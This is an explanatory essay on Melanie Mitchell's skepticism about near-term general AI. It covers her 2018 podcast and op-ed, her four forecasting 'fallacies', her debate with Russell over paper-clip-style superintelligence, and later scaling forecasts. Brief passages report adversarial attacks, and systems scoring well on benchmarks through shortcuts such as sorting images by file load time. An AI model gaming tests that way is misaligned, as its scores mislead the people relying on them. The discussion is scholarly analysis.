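# Melanie Mitchell on Brain Inspired, and her argument that AI is harder than we think

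## The 2018 interview and the argument behind it

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist who studies complex systems and has long doubted forecasts that machines will soon match human intelligence. On 18 December 2018 she was the guest on episode 22 of *Brain Inspired*, a podcast about neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI). The 59-minute episode, *BI 022 Melanie Mitchell* (2018), has the subtitle "Complexity, and AI Shortcomings".

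Brain Inspired's summary of the interview lists the topics as the limits of AI "in its current deep learning state", what the field needs in order to move toward general AI, and what complexity is and how it relates to AI and neuroscience. On the first topic, the summary refers to an opinion piece that Mitchell had written for the New York Times the month before. The show notes link to that piece and to a talk of hers but include no transcript, so her reasoning is easiest to follow in what she wrote and said elsewhere around that time. Her paper "Why AI is Harder Than We Think", on four assumptions that she believes mislead forecasters, appeared in April 2021, 28 months after the interview. She discussed it that June with another podcaster, Jim Rutt, in Metacast's *Currents 036* (2021).

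Paul Middlebrooks, the host of *Brain Inspired*, is a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University who started the show in 2018. He studies how activity in the brain's movement areas underlies the natural behavior of mice, according to The Transmitter's *Paul Middlebrooks*. He makes the podcast for people who want to learn about neuroscience and AI in some depth, and according to Brain Inspired, it is not for a general audience. Mitchell was heard on the show again at least once, asking the AI researcher Ken Stanley a question in October 2020, according to the catalogue *Explore every episode of Brain Inspired*.

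Mitchell began college in physics, switched to mathematics and did some research in astronomy before turning to computer science. In *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Santa Fe Institute's podcast Complexity, she recalled reading *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on minds and self-reference, and then persuading Hofstadter to take her on as a graduate student. She earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan under Hofstadter and John Holland, a pioneer of programs that evolve by imitating natural selection. Her thesis project was Copycat, a program that solves analogy puzzles made of letters. At the time of the podcast she held posts at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico for the study of complex systems. Her book *Complexity: A Guided Tour* won the 2010 Phi Beta Kappa Science Book Award,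 according to the biography accompanying her MIT talk *Artificial Intelligence and the “Barrier of Meaning”*. She published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* in 2019.

Deep learning, the method whose limits she discussed with Middlebrooks, means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Such a network is a program made of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes a signal to the next layer. To teach a network to tell cats from dogs, engineers feed it photographs labeled with the right answers. An algorithm measures how far the output is from the right answer, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Engineers don't write rules about features such as whiskers. All the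 knowledge comes from examples and ends up in the weights, as Mitchell put it on a slide in *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, a talk from about 2019.

In 2018 this produced mostly narrow AI, meaning systems that engineers build or train for one task or a small family of tasks. A program that beats champions at Go may be unable to play checkers. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions differ, which matters when people bet on when AGI will arrive. In the New York Times, Mitchell used the term "human-level A.I." without defining it.

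### The op-ed

*Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, by Mitchell, appeared in The New York Times on 5 November 2018, six weeks before the episode. Mitchell opened with promises being made about AI at the time. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in 2015 that within five to ten years his company's AI would do better than people at vision, hearing, language and "general cognition". Shane Legg, chief scientist of the AI company DeepMind, expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell wrote that she had seen such predictions fail before and was "certain these latest forecasts will fall short as well". Her talk slides include some of the earlier ones, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

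Past failed forecasts are some reason to distrust the next one, but they don't show what the next system will do. So most of the op-ed is about how the systems of 2018 failed. *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019) reprints the op-ed in the journal *Information* with small changes of wording and gives references for most of the failures.

Some of her examples were everyday mistakes. Her phone transcribed the "bareheaded man" in "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as a "bear headed man." Google Translate translated the pig's "pen" into French as *stylo*, a writing pen. Other examples came from experiments in which slight changes to the input made performance collapse. Adding a little noise to a picture of a face made the best face-recognition programs perform much worse. When researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner of a living-room photograph, vision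 programs began to misidentify other objects in the room. Programs that answered questions about a document gave wrong answers after someone added a short, irrelevant snippet to the end. A program that had learned a video game to a "superhuman" level failed when the background color changed or the paddle moved. Her slides show the moved paddle in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. In the altered version, the paddle is slightly higher on the screen.

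A person who had learned Breakout would hardly notice. Mitchell took this as a sign that the program had never learned the ideas of "ball" and "paddle", only responses to particular arrangements of pixels.

She was more worried by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often very slightly, to fool a network. Instead of adding random noise, an attacker can work out which small pixel changes will push the network's output furthest toward a wrong answer, and make only those. The altered image can look identical to the original to a person. Mitchell described stickers on a stop sign that could make a self-driving car read it as a yield sign, and audio that sounds like background music to a listener but gives a hidden command to Siri or Alexa. Researchers had shown such attacks in nearly every area where people used AI, including medical imaging. The attacks showed what hackers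 could do "in principle", as she said of those on images, and she did not report any crimes or crashes.

Mitchell concluded from this that the programs "do not—in any humanlike way—understand" their inputs or outputs. The phrase "barrier of meaning" in her title comes from Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician and philosopher who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever crash through that barrier. Mitchell uses the phrase to mean the gap between processing data and understanding what the data are about.

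The failures are well documented for the systems of that period, but the diagnosis is harder to establish. People who understand a scene still fall for optical illusions, so being fooled doesn't show that a system understands nothing. Mitchell's inference depends on the kind of error: the network's answer changes because of differences that mean nothing to a person. In the *Complexity* interview she offered an explanation based on a distinction from psychology between perceptual categories and concepts. A network trained on labelled photographs can tell cats from cows, so it has perceptual categories. A concept, in her sense, belongs to a mental model that people can also reason with and connect to touch, sound and language. She argued that categories without concepts are easy to manipulate. Her example was a face-recognition system that identifies her host with great confidence, but identifies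 him as Brad Pitt with equal confidence when he puts on glasses with a certain pattern on the frames. Her account is plausible, though it leaves open whether a network could acquire concepts from more and better training.

Her remedy was to study people. She wrote that human understanding rests on common sense, the everyday knowledge of how objects behave and what other people want, and on the ability to form abstract concepts and make analogies. Researchers had tried for decades to give machines both, with little progress. In the meantime, she thought the greatest danger in AI was that people would trust it too much and give it too much autonomy, and she quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos on computers: "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world." She gave little weight to worries about superintelligence.

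The op-ed concludes that getting past the barrier would "likely require a step backward for the field", away from ever bigger networks and datasets and toward the study of intelligence as a science. The field did not take that step, and by March 2021, in Brain Inspired's *BI 100.3 Special* (2021), Middlebrooks was asking former guests about the "continual surprising progress" that had come from scaling up. He also asked whether more scaling could lead to human-level AGI. The vast majority said no, so Mitchell's doubts were common among the scientists on his show even after the first results of scaling.

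### The workshop on the barrier of meaning

In October 2018, the month before the op-ed, Mitchell and the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song organized a three-day workshop at the Santa Fe Institute. Thirty people attended from fields including robotics, developmental psychology, animal behavior and philosophy. One was a researcher from Google and another was from Facebook. Mitchell (2020) reported their discussions in *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*.

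The report is more cautious than the op-ed. In the op-ed, the lack of understanding "renders" programs open to error and attack. In the report, it "may underlie" their limitations, and Mitchell notes that researchers were still debating whether more data or more layers would fix the problem. The organizers had asked in advance whether a lack of understanding makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, and whether some defense might work without understanding. So her fellow specialists were treating the link between brittleness and meaning, on which the op-ed mostly relies, as an open question.

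The participants in a meeting called "Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning" all shared the intuition that AI systems lacked something humanlike. This is weak evidence, because people who accept an invitation to a meeting with that title are not a random sample. They also couldn't say exactly what was missing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called terms like "understanding" suitcase words, because people pack so many meanings into them. The participants gave up on a definition and listed things that tend to accompany understanding in humans and other animals.

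The list starts with core knowledge, which infants have at birth or develop very early: objects exist, one event causes another, and other people have minds. Next is the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. Standard machine learning assumes that the examples a system is used on come from the same statistical distribution as its training data, and much of the field's mathematics depends on that assumption. Human learning regularly violates it. A developmental psychologist at the workshop pointed out that mothers exaggerate sounds near the boundaries between phonemes when they talk to babies. Babies pay more attention to these edge cases than to normal speech and generalize from them easily.

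One participant proposed a test for whether a machine understands a word such as "jump". The machine should jump when told to, recognize who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently near people.

The list also included the ability to monitor one's own thinking and the use of causal models, which represent cause and effect. Mitchell gave an example of causal reasoning in the *Complexity* interview. A program that learns from criminal records may find that people from certain zip codes reoffend more often, and it will then use zip codes to predict who will reoffend, but a person knows that a zip code itself doesn't cause anyone to end up in prison.

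The workshop participants also discussed how researchers measure progress. Programs had quickly passed the human score on SQuAD, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it, but they still found answering questions in general very hard. The participants suspected that the programs relied on shortcuts, patterns that yield right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. Even the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions whose designers had tried to rule out "cheap tricks", turned out to contain statistical clues to the answers. The group disagreed about how to fix this. Some wanted many small tests instead of one big one, some wanted to retire each test quickly, and others wanted the field to stop competing on benchmarks.

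One participant challenged the framing, saying that anyone who believes understanding is "some unified, generalized process" ought to show it in data from human brains and behavior. The objection is serious because, if understanding is a loose bundle of abilities, there may be no single barrier for AI to break through, and machines could acquire the abilities one at a time and in an unfamiliar order. Mitchell published the remark and conceded that nobody at the workshop could say how to tell whether a system "actually" understands. In a later interview about language models, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, she argues that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

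### Complexity and emergence

The other half of the episode's title comes from the study of complex systems, the field in which Mitchell has spent much of her career. A complex system has many parts that follow fairly simple rules without central control. Their interactions produce behavior that no part has alone, which researchers call emergent. In a well-known computer model of flocking, which Mitchell describes as influential in the *Complexity* interview, each simulated bird responds only to its neighbors, yet the flock turns together without any bird planning it.

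Mitchell got into the subject through Hofstadter, who held that intelligence is emergent too. In his view, many small processes, each well below the level of a thought, run at once in the mind. They share information and compete, and concepts emerge from these interactions. He did not mean the firing of particular brain cells, though he assumed the account would eventually have to map onto the brain.

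If that is right, one can't build a mind by collecting skills. An engineer who builds separate systems to recognize faces, translate and play Go has reproduced some of what an intelligence can do, but not the interactions that give rise to those abilities in people. Perception illustrates what Mitchell thinks is lost. When people walk into a room, their expectations about rooms continually shape what they see, and what they see corrects their expectations. The deep networks she was describing used feedback while they learned, but once trained, they passed signals only from input to output. She also thought that AI researchers had neglected social intelligence, the models people build of one another, and that self-driving cars would need it among pedestrians and other drivers. She said that would involve "something quite different from these narrow tasks".

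Emergence alone gives no reason to doubt deep learning, however. A large neural network is also a mass of simple units with nobody in charge, and the theory of complex systems does not rule out general abilities emerging in one that is big enough and has seen enough data. To argue that deep learning will not produce intelligence, Mitchell needs a further claim, that the networks lack some necessary ingredient. She made a claim of this kind about programs that evolve by simulated natural selection. Biological evolution can add whole levels of organization, as when single cells gave rise to bodies with organs, and she said that no program could yet do anything like it. She would be "very surprised" if someone left a computer running overnight and woke to find an intelligent system that nobody understood, but she allowed that it could happen.

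Mitchell was less definite about neural networks. She saw progress leveling off and thought that going further would require some major new discovery. But when she asked more generally whether progress would come from more computing power and data or would require something really new, she called it "the big question" and did not answer it.

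## Four assumptions that Mitchell says mislead AI forecasters

After the 2018 op-ed, which was mostly about the mistakes machines make, Mitchell (2021) turned to forecasters' mistakes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She wanted to explain a cycle almost as old as the field. During an "AI spring", apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to promise rapid progress, and governments and companies invest. When progress stalls, funding and jobs disappear in an "AI winter". In a June 2021 interview, transcribed as The Jim Rutt Show's *Melanie Mitchell on Why AI is Hard*, she explained that by AI she meant roughly what the founders meant in the 1950s, a machine that can do the things that define intelligence in people.

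Her examples of failed forecasts span six decades:

| Year | Source of the forecast | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | The New York Times, on a US Navy demonstration of the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks | A computer that walks, talks, sees, writes, reproduces itself and is conscious | No date |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines that can do any work a man can do | 1980 |
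| 1961 | Claude Shannon | Something close to the robots of science fiction | 1971 to 1976 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problems of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 2015 | The Guardian | Drivers become permanent back-seat passengers | From 2020 |
| 2016 | Business Insider | 10 million self-driving cars on the road | 2020 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million Teslas with full self-driving software | 2020 |

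(Mitchell takes Simon's forecast from a book of 1960. Her talk slides had dated it to 1965.)

The optimism of the 1960s ended in the first AI winter. Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problems, and James Lighthill told the British government in a 1973 report that the field's prospects were poor. Funding returned in the early 1980s for Japan's Fifth Generation computing project and for expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that funding might collapse within five years if autonomous vehicles failed "to roll", and about five years later a new winter began. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications. Her title adapts "AI was harder than we thought," a remark made at the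 field's fiftieth anniversary by John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence".

The table is a selection of bold statements, so it can't be used to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. Driverless taxis have since gone into service, so the forecasts for 2020 were wrong about the date and the scale but right that the technology was possible. In two surveys, published in 2016 and 2018, the median AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2060. Mitchell counts these forecasts as optimistic too, but it is too early to know whether they were wrong.

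She traces the overconfidence to four assumptions and calls them fallacies, though she agreed with Rutt that this might not be the right term. A fallacy is a fault in reasoning, and someone who reasons badly can still reach a true belief. If nobody has good grounds for an assumption, forecasts that depend on it deserve less confidence. To show that human-level AI is far away, Mitchell would also have to show that the assumption is false.

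### "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence"

After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, admirers hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering program, "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 later received similar praise. Mitchell objects that calling an achievement a first step assumes that more steps of the same kind lead to the goal. Her objection comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) compared this assumption to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward a Moon landing.

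According to Dreyfus, the obstacle that people overlook is always common sense, and Mitchell agrees. The lack of it stopped the expert systems of the 1980s. The specialists who wrote the rules left out everyday knowledge they didn't realize they were using, so the programs broke on cases the specialists hadn't anticipated. Doug Lenat tried to supply the missing knowledge one statement at a time, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. Mitchell told Rutt that this hadn't given computers common sense either.

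The monkey comparison works because everyone knows where the Moon is and roughly what it takes to get there. Nobody knows as much about general intelligence, so the comparison exposes a bad inference but can't show that a particular program isn't progress toward it. Dreyfus went further and saw no reason to think that AI was possible. Mitchell disagrees, and told Rutt that intelligent machines are very possible and very hard to make. She gave a talk with the same title as the paper at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarize this point cautiously, in effect treating the continuum as unproven. They write that there "may be" significant differences between narrow and general intelligence, and that advances in one may not apply to the other.

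Some critics thought Mitchell had underrated the evidence that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, pointed out that methods developed for one game had quickly carried over to others. The reviewer also guessed, using an admittedly crude rule of thumb, that chess amounts to 0.001 percent of general intelligence and GPT-3 to 1 percent. On those numbers, GPT-3 is a thousand times more general than a chess program and only a hundred times less general than a person, so it is closer to the person on a logarithmic scale. But putting all three on one scale assumes the continuum that the numbers are supposed to support.

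A better reason for doubting Mitchell is that a single language model can do many different tasks. Deep Blue could only play chess, while a language model uses the same weights to translate, summarize, answer questions and write computer programs. Dreyfus is still right that success at a thousand tasks doesn't guarantee success at the next one. But the monkey comparison is much weaker when one system already does many of the things that skeptics once listed as separate problems. Skeptics now have to explain what is still missing and why more training won't supply it.

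A 2026 commentary in Nature declared that AGI had arrived, arguing that language models show enough breadth and depth by the standard people apply to one another. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that this is true only "if we squint". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objected that such claims mistake high benchmark scores, which are often easy to game, for flexibility in the real world. Mitchell's third fallacy also concerns what such scores mean.

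### "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard"

People tend to judge the difficulty of a task by how much effort it takes them, so they consider chess harder than walking down a crowded sidewalk. For machines the reverse has often been true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

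His explanation was evolutionary. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain carry "a billion years of experience" of surviving in the world, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top. People see and move so well that they notice the effort only in tasks like multiplying large numbers or planning a chess attack, so they think these are the difficult parts of intelligence.

Mitchell argues that prominent researchers have made this mistake. Herbert Simon held that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognize their mother, which leaves out perception altogether. In 2016 Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. When researchers at DeepMind described Go as one of "the most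 challenging of domains", Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging. As a counterexample, she cited the psychologist Gary Marcus's point that charades, which a six-year-old can play, requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking.

This is the only one of the four assumptions that Mitchell can show to be false, at least as a general rule, because a machine that beats a grandmaster but can't do what a toddler does is a counterexample. The LessWrong reviewer agreed, but replied that machine-learning researchers had learned this lesson long ago, so it has little bearing on present forecasts. Ng's remark suggests that some of them had not learned it.

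A more awkward problem is that the paradox describes the past well but doesn't predict which tasks will turn out to be hard. In her 2018 op-ed, Mitchell used a translation error to show what machines lacked, but her 2021 paper lists translation among hundreds of languages as one of the things that had proved relatively easy. The same paper puts carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges, and chatbots now do it fluently. Solving complex mathematical problems is on her easy list, so machines that excel at mathematics are no evidence against her. A forecaster also can't learn much about household robots from them. Mitchell acknowledged the gap by listing how to assess a domain's difficulty for AI, compared with humans, as an open question at the end of the paper.

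### "The lure of wishful mnemonics"

McDermott, who gave the warning about autonomous vehicles, had complained in 1976 about "wishful mnemonics", his term for the hopeful names that programmers gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed that it understands without showing it, and may fool many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested naming the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it does any understanding.

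Mitchell collected modern examples of human terms applied to AI. An IBM executive boasted that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and the lead researcher on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo described what it "thought" about its chances during a match. She questions even the word "learning". A person who has learned to open one door can usually manage a different knob, but getting machines to apply a skill in new situations was still an unsolved problem, studied in a subfield called transfer learning.

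She extended McDermott's idea from programs to the benchmarks that researchers use to test them. One of the most widely cited was the RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset. On such a test, researchers have programs and people answer the same questions about the same passages. The people are typically workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A higher score for the program means only that it answered more of these questions correctly than those workers did. But because the test has "reading comprehension" in its name, news reports describe the result more broadly, as in the 2018 CNN Business headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading".

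A program can earn a high score by using a shortcut. If most passages in a test contain only one date, a program that answers every "When" question with the date will do very well without understanding the text, but it will go wrong when a passage has two. Mitchell's later column for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, describes a real case from image recognition. A researcher who was suspicious of a program's good results found that it sorted images by how long each file took to open, not by their content. This worked because images of different classes were stored in different databases.

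Researchers can answer that words like "goal" are shorthand. The LessWrong reviewer found it easy to replace "AlphaGo's goal" with a statement about the mathematical function that the program's play minimizes, and thought better journalism was the remedy for public confusion. Mitchell had already granted that the scientists at IBM and DeepMind know the words are shorthand, but argued that they mislead the public and can "unconsciously shape" how experts see their own systems. She supports the claim about the public with headlines. Her evidence about experts is weaker, because her quotations show how they talk but not that the vocabulary changed anybody's forecast.

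A misleading name also doesn't show that the ability is absent. McDermott wrote that the programmer begs the question "until proven innocent", which allows that the program may later turn out to have the ability. A high score on a reading test doesn't prove that the machine can read. To show that it can't, someone has to find the shortcut it used, or change the test so that shortcuts stop working and see whether the score falls.

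### "Intelligence is all in the brain"

Mitchell told Rutt that most of the negative feedback on the paper was about the fourth fallacy, the assumption that thinking is information processing and that the body only delivers the input and carries out the output. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built early AI on a version of this idea. They hypothesized that manipulating symbols, as a digital computer does, is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Neural network researchers dropped the symbols but still left out the body. If the idea is right, forecasters can predict AI's progress partly by comparing the hardware of computers and brains. The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared the trillions of connections in a brain with the billions in the largest networks of the time and trusted hardware engineers to close the gap. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely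 than not that 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Mitchell remarked that this estimate assumes no body is needed.

She contrasts this with embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends on having a body and acting in the world. Neuroscientists have found extensive links between the brain structures that control cognition and those that control the senses and movement. Psychologists and linguists argue that many, if not all, abstract concepts have a physical basis, partly because everyday language is full of bodily metaphors, such as grasping an argument or feeling close to a friend. Mitchell says emotion matters too, though AI researchers have tended to treat it as an obstacle to reason. Rutt mentioned a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had lost his emotions through brain damage and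 could no longer decide what to have for breakfast.

Several of her correspondents brought up the physicist Stephen Hawking, who did brilliant work while almost completely paralyzed. She called such arguments specious. Hawking grew up in a healthy body, so his case shows that a mind can keep working without movement once it has formed, but it doesn't show that one could form without movement.

The LessWrong reviewer replied differently, arguing that even if the rest of the body does contribute to thinking, a machine might need 2, 10 or even 100 times Carlsmith's figure. That would be at most 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, which hardware would reach in time. But this reply treats the body as a second processor, which isn't what most embodied-cognition researchers have in mind. A commenter on the review came closer to their view by arguing that a body lets a learner experiment. A baby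 who pushes a block one way and then another can compare the results and learn about cause and effect, which is much harder to do by watching. The commenter added that robot arms or a good simulation might work just as well. If so, engineers could meet the need for embodiment, and it gives no reason to think general AI is impossible.

All of Mitchell's evidence here comes from humans and other animals, the only general intelligences that have been available to study. It leaves open whether a system without a body could match people, and she was careful to tell Rutt only that such a system "may not be possible".

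### Superintelligence with a fixed goal

Mitchell also finds the fourth fallacy in a well-known argument about the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paper clips, its only goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by eliminating the human population. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, objected that the machine in such stories surpasses every human at everything, including social skills, yet lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted these outcomes. She doubted that anyone could "insert" a goal into a general intelligence. She thought its goals would develop along with the rest of its intelligence, through life in human society, and that its common sense and social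 judgment would temper how it pursued them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had defined intelligence more narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. Because that skill can serve any goal, he concluded that how intelligent a machine is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. He called this the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. He also warned against expecting humanlike motives in a machine that evolution did not produce.

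Russell defended the thesis in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued, for example, that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17. Mitchell could answer that a car is a narrow system and her claim concerns general ones. Russell's reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks is harder for her to answer. Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may well be aware of the trouble, but if its goal leaves out what people value, the trouble is "none of its concern".

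Common sense includes knowing what people want, but it's possible to know this without caring about it. Many people have emotions, a strong sense of self and a good understanding of others, and use them to do harm. So even if Mitchell is right that general intelligence requires such traits, a machine that had them could still be dangerous.

Mitchell and Russell debated the matter in person on the Munk Debates podcast. The motion was that the pursuit of "true AI" is one of the era's great existential risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Russell argued for the motion and, according to the Computing Community Consortium, cited King Midas, whose wish for gold was granted literally. Mitchell replied that true AI was too far off to be a short-term existential risk, and that surveillance and biased or untrustworthy systems deserved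 more attention. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* suggests that the two meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the power to steer the future toward a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to being helpful, which includes understanding what people really want from an incomplete instruction. The paper-clip machine isn't intelligent in Mitchell's sense, but it would be just as powerful.

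In the 2019 op-ed, Mitchell wrote that she believed general intelligence can't be separated from human shortcomings such as emotion and bias, but that she "can't prove it". In the Quanta column, she wrote that "in humans, at least", intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals and values. Bostrom also qualified his thesis, which implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible. He did not claim that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine whatever goal one liked. Evidence about human minds can't refute a claim of logical possibility, but it gives some reason to doubt that engineers would in practice end up with a single-minded superintelligence. Neither side has proof on that practical question.

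Mitchell treated the idea of a "pure" intelligence as a separate, fifth fallacy in her workshop talk, but made it part of the fourth in the paper. Millhouse and colleagues describe it as the belief that one can characterize intelligence without considering the limitations, biases, strategies or goals of any particular kind of agent. Human learning depends on curiosity, watching where other people look, and wanting to cooperate and imitate. Their report concludes that it would be "too hasty" to dismiss these as quirks of human design, since any general intelligence might need something like them.

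### Common sense and a science of intelligence

At the end of the paper, Mitchell returned to common sense, which she described as an umbrella term for what the AI systems of the time lacked. It includes knowing many facts about the world and using them to recognize a situation, predict what will happen next and decide what to do. Much as she had in 2018, she thought machines would need abstraction, analogy and the core knowledge that infants have. "No one yet knows how to capture such knowledge or abilities in machines," she wrote. She suggested studying how young children develop them, an approach that Alan Turing had recommended in 1950 when he proposed building a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's. In a footnote, she explained that machines should think like people because they need the same basic knowledge of the human world if they are to work with people in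 it.

She also asked for a better vocabulary for what machines can do, and for AI researchers to work more closely with the other sciences that study intelligence. She thought the field was still at the stage of alchemy, a comparison the computer scientist Terry Winograd had made in 1977. Like alchemists, he said, AI researchers were trying different combinations to see what happened, without a satisfactory theory. But he added that the alchemists' practical experience had supplied the data from which others could develop chemistry.

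## The case that general AI is near, and the record since 2018

Winograd's alchemists gathered useful data before anyone had a theory to explain it, and some people expect the same of AI. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly agrees with Mitchell that nobody knows how intelligence works, in people or in machines. But he thinks the machines will come first and the theory will follow, as germ theory followed the microscope. His reason is that researchers can take an artificial mind apart and run experiments on it that they would never run on a person. In her 2018 op-ed, Mitchell had recommended developing the theory first.

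### Scaling without a theory

A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text, and its weights change after each guess, as in other deep learning. Mitchell herself explains in *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, that a model's fluency improves dramatically as designers enlarge the network and its training text.

The case for scaling starts from how much a network must learn to predict text well. It has to calculate correctly to continue a worked sum, and keeping track of what each character wants helps it continue a quarrel in a novel. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is learning "a world model", which includes people's hopes and motivations. If he is right, engineers don't need to list the abilities that make up intelligence or know how any of them works. One training process produces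 many abilities at once, and more computing power and data improve most of them. Evolution is a partial precedent, since it produced human intelligence without any theory of how intelligence works.

Benjamin Todd writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that next-word training, called pretraining, is only one of four ways in which models have improved. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, such as a computer program that passes its tests. They let models work longer on a problem before answering, and they surround models with software that lets them use tools and carry out long tasks as agents. Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, had predicted that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have.

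He then compared his own forecasts and other people's with what happened:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test with problems up to research level | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by METR, an evaluation group | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
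| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. What they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

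AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a different impression. Of five prominent forecasts that had come due by September 2026, it counts one as a hit, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the Ledger selects the most prominent predictions and marks each one right or wrong at its deadline, so a forecast that comes true three months late counts the same as one that is decades off. For judging whether AGI is near, it is more useful to ask how late a forecast was, as Todd does.

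His evidence comes mostly from benchmarks, though, and Mitchell thinks benchmarks have predicted real-life success poorly. Todd reports no large effects on employment or GDP so far, as he and most other forecasters expected.

The argument also depends on the missing abilities coming from the same source as those that have already appeared. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Even Sutskever said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he called the problem fundamental. Recent systems learn from much more than language, including images, computer code and the results of their own attempts, so LeCun and Browning's objection applies less to them than to the systems of 2022, while Sutskever's applies to both.

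### Who says AGI is near, and what they mean

In her 2018 op-ed, Mitchell singled out Shane Legg's forecast of human-level AI in the mid-2020s as one that would fail. Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, now provisionally puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026). He has used the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which is a lower bar than matching the best human minds. His new estimate implies that the AI he forecast had not arrived by November 2026. If it arrives next year, his old forecast will have been off by only a few years.

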